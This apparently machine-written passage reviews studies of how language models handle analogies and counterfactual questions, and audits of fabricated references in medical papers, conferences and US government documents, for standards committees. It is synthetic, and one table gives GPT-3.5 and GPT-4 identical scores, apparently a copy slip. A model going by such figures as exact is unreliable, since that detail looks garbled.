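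GPT-3 also failed when Webb and colleagues gave it a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles, then asked how to move gumballs between two bowls with a cardboard tube, a cane and other objects. When asked, the model correctly matched the parts of the story to the parts of the problem, but its solutions made no mechanical sense. The researchers attributed this to a poor grasp of how physical objects behave. A model can therefore explain an analogy correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, which matters for technical work.

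Critics suspected that GPT-3 had succeeded because the puzzles resembled its training text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell altered the puzzles in ways that should make no difference to someone who understands them. For example, they swapped letters in the alphabet and showed the solver the new order. If e and m trade places, abcd changes to abcm, and ijkl changes to ijke. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest letter problems, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered ones. Both people and models did poorly on the hardest problems.

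The digit grids gave a more mixed result.

| | Original grids | Missing cell moved | Digits replaced by symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected the models' accuracy, so they had not simply memorised sequences of numbers. Moving the missing cell away from the bottom right corner lowered their accuracy by about 33 percentage points, even though GPT-4 could identify where the gap was. On the story task, GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 cases when the right answer came first and in 13 of 18 when it came second, while people scored 78% in either order. Rewording the right answer lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%, but 18 stories are too few to show that rewording affected the model more.

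Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count positions in a list, which language models do badly, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of poor analogical reasoning. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find each letter's position and did about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell replied that a solver can see which letter follows b without knowing that b is sixth in the shuffled alphabet. They also pointed out that code helped less with problems such as sorting a string.

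Another experiment suggests that counting does not explain everything. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave simple letter puzzles to adults, to children aged 7 to 9 and to several models, then repeated them with Greek letters and with a made-up list of symbols. Adults scored 88%, 91% and 89% on the three alphabets, and children 62%, 66% and 67%. GPT-4o fell from 85% to 63% to 48%, and Claude 3.5 from 68% to 62% to 46%. Yet Claude 3.5 could name the symbols before and after a given one about equally well in all three alphabets, so it had the knowledge the puzzles required but often failed to apply it.

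The two sides disagree about which skills are part of analogy and which only support it. A committee does not need to settle this, because it gets a wrong answer either way. However, the explanation does affect the remedy. A short program can look up a letter's position, but it cannot determine whether a 60-year-old's back tolerates the same load as a 20-year-old's.

### What newer models do

Reasoning models solve many of these puzzles. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the models scored between 83% and 91% on analogical questions, higher than on deductive ones. Their accuracy can still fall sharply when the problems get harder. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) extended a set of grid puzzles with longer rules, a wider range of values and simulated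 uncertainty about what each cell contained. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 87% to 17%, close to chance, and DeepSeek R1 from 81% to 23%. Unlike a swapped alphabet, these changes make the problem harder for anyone, so the drop doesn't prove that the models relied on surface features.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such reliance directly. They used 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Given the grids as numbers, o3 got 77% right, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. The researchers also asked both to state the rule in words. When o3 could use programming tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on something the designers had not intended.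 For people it was about 7%, although the team couldn't classify another 19% of their rules.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed removing the two smallest shapes and breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, although these numbers were arbitrary labels. Its rule fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second smallest of the rarest numbers and happened to be right.

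The same thing could happen with the lifting limit. A model might advise against applying it to the whole workforce because the experiment is from 1978. The advice would be right, so a committee that checked only the advice would accept it. But given a new experiment on young men, the model might approve the limit for everyone.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,600 newly generated puzzles of this type and ten grids to solve in each. The best of the openly available models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right on average, but no model solved all ten grids in as many as 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. So the models probably find a rule that works on every grid for some puzzles, and a rule that works on only some of the grids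 for others. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models represent operations such as moving or recolouring an object in similar ways across very different puzzles, which is evidence of some abstraction.

Analogies between distant subjects seem harder. In *ARCANA*, Chen and Wang (2026) had models connect real objects and physical phenomena with changes in a grid, and found a distinct gap between models and people. For stories, *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) reports that earlier tests found human-level performance when the stories looked alike. When they didn't, scores were low, often worse than guessing, as one would expect if the models preferred a story with familiar details to one with the right structure.

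None of these papers covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

### From puzzles to chemicals and people

Puzzle scores are weak evidence about how a model will perform on standards work. Using them to predict how it will judge a lifting limit is itself an analogy, and some of the similarities it relies on are doubtful. A puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a paper on lifting may not mention that age matters. On the other hand, a model's training data includes a great deal about age and strength but nothing about a puzzle's made-up alphabet.

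Two studies of toxicity come closer to read-across. *PharmAgents* (2025) describes a drug discovery system in which a model predicts whether a molecule is toxic, partly by comparing it with similar ones in a reference set of 9,000 chemicals. GPT-4o did best on 200 test chemicals. Larger models depended less on the similar molecules, perhaps because they had already learned more chemistry. This makes the score hard to interpret, because a model could have memorized the toxicity of the test chemicals instead of reading across, and committees need help with chemicals that nobody has tested.

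*ToxReason* (2026) scores a model's predictions and reasoning separately. The model predicts whether a chemical harms the liver, heart or kidneys and explains how. Another language model then compares the explanation with the known chain of biological events that leads to the harm. A committee needs both scores, because a model that makes a correct prediction based on the wrong mechanism may be wrong about the next chemical. However, the reasoning score depends on how reliably the second model judges explanations.

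### A test that reviewers can run

A reviewer can adapt Lewis and Mitchell's method to the committee's own question by changing a feature of the new case that should affect the answer, then one that shouldn't, and checking whether the model's answer changes each time.

For the lifting limit, the reviewer gives the model a description of the experiment and a paragraph about a warehouse, and asks whether about 90% of the warehouse staff would find 25 kg acceptable. In the original version, the staff are men aged 19 to 25, and the answer should be "yes". In the second version, they are men and women aged 20 to 64, and the answer should change to "no" or "the evidence doesn't settle this". In the third version, the staff are the young men again, but they lift boxes of tiles instead of books. The boxes are the same size and weight, so the answer should still be "yes".

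The reviewer has to put the change in the description, not in the question. Asking whether it matters that some of the workers are women reveals the answer.

Each version needs several runs. When Beger and colleagues repeated 48 puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Suppose the reviewer runs each version ten times. If the model fails to say yes in two runs of the original, two with the tiles and nine with the mixed workforce, it is probably responding to the workforce. If the figures were two, seven and three, it would be responding to the tiles, and the reviewer could not rely on its advice on the limit, even where it was correct. The reviewer should also vary the order of the answer options between runs, because it strongly affected GPT-4.

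An expert has to decide in advance which features matter, since the test can't show that. Age and sex are also easy cases because many texts link them to strength. A harder version would keep the young men but raise the pace from one lift a minute to six. For read-across, the reviewer can list what the body turns each chemical into and replace the chemicals' names with letters so that the model can't recall their toxicity. The answer should change if the new chemical's breakdown product is changed from acetic acid to formic acid, but not if its smell is changed.

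## Counterfactual questions: what would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as "she would still have her fingertip if the machine had had a guard". Researchers can estimate the average effect of guards by comparing groups of machines with and without them, but that average does not establish what would have happened in one particular accident, because nobody can run the same shift again with a guard in place.

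Committees face counterfactual questions when they justify a requirement and again when they review it. A committee with 30 accident reports wants to know how many of the injuries a guard would have prevented. Ten years later, it wants to know how many injuries there would have been without the standard.

### Injuries with and without the rule

In the guard study, the adjusted proportion of operators injured in a year was 11% on machines without guards and 5.5% on machines with them. If these rates hold and no confounding remains, then on 40,000 machines with one operator each, 4,400 operators would be injured in a year without guards and 2,200 with them, a net fall of half.

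A language model might conclude that the standard prevents 2,200 injuries a year. This is right only if no manufacturer would have fitted guards without the standard. If 60% would have done so anyway, perhaps because insurers demanded it, the injury rate without the standard would have been

0.6 × 5.5% + 0.4 × 11% = 7.7%

or 3,080 injuries, so the standard prevents 880. Both answers use the same correct rates. They differ because of an assumption about manufacturers, which no study of guards and injuries can supply.

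### One injured worker

Because guards halve injuries, if a worker lost a fingertip on an unguarded machine, the probability that a guard would have prevented her injury could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

The range arises because guards might also cause injuries, for instance if a hinged guard traps a hand. The two injury rates show only the net effect. Here are two possible groups of 1,000 workers:

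| | If guards never cause an injury | If guards cause as many injuries as the rates allow |
|---|---|---|
| Injured with or without a guard | 55 | 0 |
| Injured only without a guard | 55 | 110 |
| Injured only with a guard | 0 | 55 |
| Not injured either way | 890 | 835 |

Both groups have 110 injuries without guards and 55 with them. Even a very large randomised experiment could not distinguish the groups, because the same worker's year can't be observed both with and without a guard. But the worker who lost her fingertip is one of the 110 injured without guards. A guard would have protected 55 of those workers in the first group and all 110 in the second.

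Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity (PN). If r₀ is the risk without a guard and r₁ the lower risk with one, and there is no confounding, then

(r₀ − r₁) / r₀ ≤ PN ≤ min(r₀, 1 − r₁) / r₀

The lower limit holds because workers who would be injured either way can't outnumber those injured with a guard, so at least r₀ − r₁ of all workers would be injured only without one. The upper limit holds because workers a guard would save from injury can't outnumber either those injured without a guard or those unharmed with one. Here the limits are 0.055/0.11 = 50% and 0.11/0.11 = 100%. Tian and Pearl prove that only further assumptions can narrow them. If guards never cause an injury, the probability is exactly the lower limit.

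The lower limit also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, r₀/r₁. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible, since the cause is then more likely than not to have been necessary for the harm. Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative. With a relative risk of 1.5, the probability that the cause was necessary could be as low as 33% or well above 50%, and the claim would fail under the rule either way.

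A model's unqualified answer of "50%" omits the assumption that guards cause no injuries. This omission matters for the guard's design as well as for the worker. If the second group is the real one, guards prevent 110 injuries but cause 55, and the committee should probably examine the hinge.

Accident reports could help narrow the range. Suppose investigators find that the guard played a part in at most 11 of the 55 injuries on guarded machines. Then at least 44 of those workers would have been injured even without the guard. A guard would therefore have prevented at most 66 of the 110 injuries, and the probability lies between 50% and 60%.

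According to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), data usually can't determine the exact value of a counterfactual probability, even when researchers know the true causal diagram. The table also assumes that each worker's outcome is settled in advance, but *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) allows for chance and still arrives at ranges. *TRACE* (2026) includes a proposition that if all the evidence is observational, no amount of debate can justify a narrower conclusion about a counterfactual than the evidence allows. Debate can still help by bringing in new evidence or identifying an assumption that everyone is willing to accept.

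### When a model gives one number

In *WorldKernel*, Rovai (2026) gave a version of Claude the full results of an imaginary experiment in which an outcome occurred in 70% of treated people and 50% of untreated people. Rovai asked five times how likely it was that a treated person with the outcome would not have had it without treatment, and the model answered 0.40 each time.

Tian and Pearl's formula gives a range of 0.29 to 0.71, so 0.40 is possible but no better supported than 0.30 or 0.60. Rovai thinks the model assumed that a person's outcomes with and without treatment are independent, but he calculates that this assumption gives 0.50. The model may instead have given the probability that treatment would have produced the outcome in an untreated person who didn't have it. If treatment never prevents the outcome, that probability is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.40. The five identical answers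 show only that the model is consistent, though they might reassure a reviewer.

Rovai then tried 300 randomly generated cases. The model's answer fell outside the possible range in 28% of them, like an answer of 30% for the injured worker. The study is a single-author preprint, and Rovai doesn't name the model version, so the exact rate may not apply to other products.

Sometimes even complete experimental results leave the direction of an effect unknown. Suppose guards work partly by slowing people down, and the committee asks what effect guards would have if people kept the same pace as without them. In Rovai's example of this kind of question, the results were compatible with anything from a fall of 38 percentage points in the outcome to a rise of 19, but the model's answer was a fall of 9 points every time.

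### Alternative histories and changed rules

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for two different tasks. One is reasoning about alternative histories, as in the guard examples. The other is solving a familiar problem under changed rules. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 25 + 38 is 64 instead of 63. Doing this sum requires no reasoning about causes. The shuffled-alphabet puzzles in the dispute over analogies were also counterfactual in this second sense.

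The best-known study of how models handle changed rules is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) by Wu and co-authors. It used 11 tasks, including arithmetic in other number bases and spatial reasoning with rotated directions. The models tested, including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, did substantially worse under the changed rules, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check of whether it understood the new rule, so misunderstanding doesn't explain its lower scores. Most scores were still better than chance, which suggests some general ability. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) concludes from these results that models often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer easily.

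All of these models are obsolete, but committees do change rules. If a standard defines "guard" to include a light beam that stops the blade, a model could read the definition correctly and then use the everyday meaning a few clauses later.

### Where counterfactual reasoning breaks down

To find out which part of the reasoning fails, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided it into four stages. With the guards, a model would have to:

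1. identify the variables: the guard, the type of plant, the pace of work (a mediator, or step between cause and effect) and the injury;
2. draw arrows between them;
3. recognise what the question changes, here from no guard to a guard;
4. work out the new pace and whether the injury still happens.

The researchers tested seven models on 11 datasets. At each stage, they supplied the correct results of the earlier stages, so that earlier mistakes didn't affect later scores. The models drew the arrows well, mostly with F1 scores above 0.9, and generally recognised the change. They had more trouble finding the mediator, which is often unstated in the text, and working out the consequences. For the final outcome, F1 scores across the datasets ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and from 0.39 to 0.64 for Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model.

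The high scores for arrows are less impressive than they look because, as Yang and colleagues point out, drawing them follows fixed rules once the variables are known.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the outcome scores of four models by 2 to 5 points, but more elaborate prompting sometimes caused errors. In one example, a marathon runner collapses, and the expected mediator is dehydration. When prompted to explore several lines of reasoning in parallel, models instead answered "lack of training" or "overexertion", which the text didn't support.

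The overall scores are hard to apply to standards because the datasets mix the two meanings of "counterfactual". The datasets include Wu's arithmetic in other number bases, along with computer code and questions about images.

### Results for models from 2026

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions about alternative histories, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. Half of the score reflects whether the answer supports each causal step it claims, and half reflects whether it covers what a good answer should contain.

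The most common fault in weak answers (those scoring below 60) was a gap in the causal chain, which appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. In addition, 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30–39% of the other models' drifted back to the real world. An account of the world without the guard standard would make this mistake if it assumed that manufacturers still followed the standard's dimensions.

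Models supported their causal steps better on questions about science and technology than on questions about history and society. GPT-5.5 scored 73 for this on science and technology and 57 on history and society. When a committee asks what manufacturers would have done without a rule, its question is closer to those about history and society, which the models found harder.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assigned these scores, which are not percentages of true statements. The score for causal steps measures coherence, so a consistent but false history could score well. The automatic scores correlated at 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between the human markers.

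Real policies provide a firmer standard for judging models' answers. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models in 8,000 trials on 40 policy questions that published research had answered. GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 68% for GPT-4.1.

In one case, nurseries introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. The models got this right in only 39% of trials. The paper argues that models struggle when a finding contradicts intuition, but its averages only partly support this. When models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, their accuracy was 68% on obvious findings and 69% on counter-intuitive ones. But step-by-step reasoning helped more on the obvious findings, by 27 points compared with 14.

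Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive questions only from 69% to 72%, because models tended to repeat the same mistake. When the prompt included a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on all the three-way questions fell from 72% to 34%. A committee should therefore avoid telling a model what its members already believe.

He chose prominent studies that the models had probably seen in training, and the questions concern average effects. GPT-5.2's excellent score is therefore weak evidence that it could judge a single accident or the effect of a rule that nobody has studied.

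High scores on formal tests need similar caution. Current reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on questions from CLadder, the collection of causal problems in everyday language. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what. This left the questions without a unique solution, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. For some types of question, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to get the answer. A simple statistical program trained on superficial features of the wording reached 87%. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the language models learned such patterns from CLadder questions in their training data.

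A useful test for committees would also reward a model for recognising that a question has no settled answer. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) does this by classing counterfactuals as valid, invalid or conditional. Suppose the guard was missing and the blade's brake had failed, and either fault alone would have caused the injury. Whether a guard would have prevented the injury depends on whether the question assumes a working brake. *CausalT5k* counts a plain yes or no to an undetermined question as a failure.

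### The altered-source test

Reviewers can also use a counterfactual to check a summary. If a model is given a paper showing that guards reduce injuries and reports that finding, it may have used the paper or only repeated the usual finding from its training data. In the altered-source test, a reviewer changes the finding in the paper and checks whether the model reports the altered finding or the original.

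For the guard study, the reviewer could swap "with guard" and "without guard" throughout a copy, so that guards appear to double injuries in both types of plant. A model that still reports a benefit is relying on memory or has misread the table. A subtler test changes the hand speed from 1.8 to 2.1 metres per second. The change has to appear in the abstract, text and tables, or the model might reasonably choose the old value. The reviewer should also run the model on the original paper several times to see how often it misreads it.

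In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), models' memory often interfered with their counterfactual reasoning. Models without extra training were right 60–75% of the time when a text added new information. When the text contradicted what they had learned, their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and their answers sometimes followed the text and sometimes followed their memory. Extra training raised accuracy to about 90% on new information but barely helped with contradictions.

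Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found almost the opposite. For 203 questions from MedEvidence, the test based on Cochrane reviews, they replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports. The substitute was a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They left the reported trial results unchanged, so a paper might now attribute the original treatment's benefits to the substitute.

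The nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the altered evidence. One responded to a trial of a "ladder" for HIV patients with a plan to subtract one group's percentage from the other's. Another suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat material that the body could absorb. Telling the models to be sceptical made little difference. With that instruction, each model's share of "uncertain" answers was still, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher than with the real treatment.

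The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed. Mo and colleagues supplied abstracts or full texts of trials, with enough evidence to answer each question, while the other study used stated premises, such as heavy rain making a child eat vegetables. A committee can't assume that its own product will rely on the supplied paper over what it learned in training, or the reverse, so it has to run the test on the kind of document it uses.

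Whether the model should follow the altered paper depends on the task. In data extraction, it should copy the value in front of it, preferably with a warning if the value looks implausible. When it helps to draft a requirement, it should question a finding that guards double the number of injuries before recommending their removal. Mo and colleagues leave open where the boundary between these cases should lie. A model that always follows its source will pass on fraudulent results, but one that discounts surprising results may reject a genuine study that overturns earlier research. The reviewer should therefore record both which finding the model reported and whether it mentioned the conflict. The reviewer should also delete the altered copies afterwards so that they don't end up in the committee's evidence.

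## Fabricated sources in published papers and official documents

A committee that never uses a language model can still rely on invented research, because the researchers whose papers it reads may have used one. Fabricated references have passed peer review at medical and computing journals and conferences, and several governments have published documents that contain them.

### One paper in 277

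In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published an audit of references in medical papers as a research letter in *The Lancet*. They took nearly 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. The papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026 and contained about 126 million references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), an article from a research centre at the University of Minnesota, the software worked in four steps:

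1. It looked up the identifier attached to each reference and retrieved the record of the work it belonged to.
2. It compared that record with the details given in the paper.
3. It put the mismatches through a series of filters to remove false alarms.
4. It searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

If none of the four databases had the title, the team counted the reference as fabricated. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, they counted it as an ordinary reference error. The software could check 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, which looks like two swapped digits, since the other accounts agree on 4,046.)

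| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of the year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

Most accounts quote a twelvefold rise from 2023 to the end of 2025, which comes from the last column. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

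Over the whole period, only about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated (97.1 million divided by 4,046). That sounds much less worrying than one paper in 277, but both figures are correct. A paper has dozens of references, any of which could be the invented one, and the average over three years also hides the rise. For a committee, the rate per paper is easier to use. If it reads 50 papers from early 2026, and each has an independent 1 in 277 chance of containing a fabricated reference, the chance that at least one of them does is

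1 − (276/277)⁵⁰ ≈ 17%

With 50 papers from 2023, the chance would be about 2%.

### What the audit could not count

The software could check only references that had a DOI or PubMed number. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) shows, in a comparison of methods, that this excluded more than a fifth of the references, some 28 million. Invented references may be more common among those excluded. Many of the references that GPT-4o fabricated in Linardon and colleagues' test had no working DOI, so an audit of this kind might have missed them.

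The team validated the software on 500 records. They estimated its precision, the share of flagged references that really are fabricated, at 91%. On that estimate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references exist. They did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software finds, as noted in Practical Neurology, so the number it missed is unknown. Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that the letter leaves out considerable detail about its methods.

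The audit also can't show where the invented references came from. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available language models would have reached print. But Topaz and his co-authors also mention paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals the archive covers. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers from 2025 that together contained 15 fabricated references and covered subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

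### Which references matter

Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 57% more than the 10.6 for other types of paper. Reviews usually have longer reference lists, which could explain part of the difference. The higher rate is still a problem for committees, because a busy expert is likely to start with a review.

Of the affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, a 2025 paper on urinary diversion techniques had 18 fabricated references among the 30 that the software checked. CIDRAP reports that all 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject and listed real urologists as authors.

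A paper on machine guards might cite a nonexistent study in its introduction to show that hand injuries are common, but this wouldn't affect the paper's own measurements. If a review article cites a nonexistent study for its hand speed figure, however, a committee that uses the figure to set a safe distance has no evidence for that distance.

People disagree about whether journals should make the same distinction when deciding whether to retract a paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary published with the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because its authors are responsible for all of it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz similarly would correct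 papers in which one or two invented references are incidental.

Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with concerning references back to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a few. PLOS was considering a system to screen references across all its journals. A committee therefore can't treat the lack of a correction notice as evidence that anyone has checked a paper's references.

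Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University called the audit "simplistic" because it did not separate references that a paper's conclusions rest on from those that hardly matter. He thinks inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations of real works are the bigger problem, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

### The estimate of 147,000

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a far larger number using a different method. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and the preprint collections arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). Preprints are papers that authors post before peer review.

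The researchers searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works, such as web pages, and extracted the remaining titles again more carefully. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked for in Google Scholar.

Some references had always failed such a search, because of typing errors or because no database listed the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not call any particular reference fabricated. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. In simplified form (they used a regression),

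fabricated references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references

For example, if the search failed for 1.0% of references in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, they would attribute the additional 0.3% to language models.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, a total of 12,738 references that month. The figure for the whole year, 146,932, is partly a projection because the researchers assumed that the trend would continue until December.

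The two studies are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues estimate from a 10% sample of recent papers that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and his colleagues found there in more than three years. The rates also differ roughly twentyfold. The excess of 0.27% reported by Zhao and colleagues is about one reference in 370, while the rate in Topaz's audit for the end of 2025 is about one in 7,700, given an average of 39 checked references per paper.

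Some of the gap arises because Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers. The audit also counted a reference only if it failed several tests, while an excess over a baseline includes the effects of anything else that has changed since 2022. If authors now cite more works that the databases don't list, the excess would rise without any fabrication. Zhao and colleagues still regard their figure as a lower bound, because their matching tolerated errors in spelling and format. The 4,046 is better evidence that particular references are false, and the 147,000 is a rougher estimate of how many false references there might be. Both studies found a steep rise from 2024.

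As Badalova and Mayr note, neither study can prove that a language model wrote a given reference. Zhao and colleagues did find indirect evidence of a link, because arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44).

### Why reputation is a poor filter

Zhao and colleagues' results give little support for the idea that a committee can avoid fabricated references by reading only published papers in good journals by established researchers. In the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, 85.3% of the estimated fabrications remained. Fabrication rates in PubMed Central were markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth. Among the rest, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear pattern.

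Papers with fabricated references tended to have less experienced senior authors and smaller teams. But the fabricated references tended to name prominent people. Where a name matched a real researcher, that person had 68.8% more publications than researchers cited in comparable genuine references, so a reference with a familiar name still needs checking.

A committee member has to open a cited paper to confirm that it exists, because a search engine may list papers that don't. When several papers cite the same nonexistent work, Google Scholar can give it its own entry, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their method accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so it would have accepted some of these nonexistent works.

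Committees on computing and networks have particular reason to be careful, because computer science and the social sciences had the highest rates. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from three major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one fabricated reference. Half of these papers were from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three fabricated references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. The researchers used strict criteria and checked every case by hand. Across all the venues they studied, they confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated, so an unmatched reference warrants investigation but does not establish fabrication.

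### Retracted studies in clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines sometimes cite unreliable sources, including retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn, usually because of serious error or fraud. Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, compared the references of 20,553 guidelines from 1991 to 2025 with a list of 63,047 retracted publications. They found references to retracted work in 487 guidelines, about 2.4%.

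In some of these cases, the retraction came after the guideline, so the panel could not have known about it. But 107 guidelines cited publications that a journal had retracted more than five years earlier, with 126 such references to 73 publications.

The researchers also read a random sample of 42 cases in which the retraction seemed to have come first. None of the guidelines mentioned the retraction, and only two expressed any doubt about the study. Most used the study as background or to support a claim or recommendation. The lists are not perfect, because the researchers could not find a retraction notice for four references in the sample.

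Retracted studies show how long a bad source can stay in a guideline even when a public notice warns against it. Most of these cases have nothing to do with language models, and a retracted study is not a fabricated source. No journal will issue a notice for a study that never existed.

An invented source can also reach a committee indirectly. The guard committee might cite a real review article that takes its figure for hand speed from a nonexistent study. Every entry in the committee's bibliography would then be genuine, and only someone who tried to trace the figure to the original measurement would discover that the study doesn't exist.

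### Suspected AI use in US health policy

In May 2025, a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health titled "Make America Healthy Again". The news site NOTUS found that it cited studies that did not exist. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that the first version had 522 footnotes and that *The Washington Post* found at least 21 dead links among them. Dead links alone are weak evidence of fabrication, because real pages also disappear.

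Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) describes how the White House put a new version of the report online the same day, replacing seven fabricated references, five of them with completely different works. The press secretary attributed the problems to "formatting issues" and declined to comment on whether anyone had used AI. BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report* reports that Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, said the errors were typical of generative AI but that he did not know whether it had played a part.

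Correcting a formatting error, such as a garbled title or page number, would leave the same study in the footnote. The commission replaced five references with different works, which means it kept its claims and looked for new evidence to support them. People developing a standard should withdraw such a claim first, then check whether any evidence supports it.

The second case reached a court. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Every programme would have to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two county governments and two organisations that work on sexual health sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, checked the seven articles that HHS had cited on the subject and described the results in a sworn declaration. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026),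 a commentary on the case, lists them:

| Articles | What Talmor found |
|---|---|
| 2 | They do not exist in any journal |
| 3 | Real authors, but the journals named never published the articles; the authors had published similar titles elsewhere |
| 2 | She did not challenge them |

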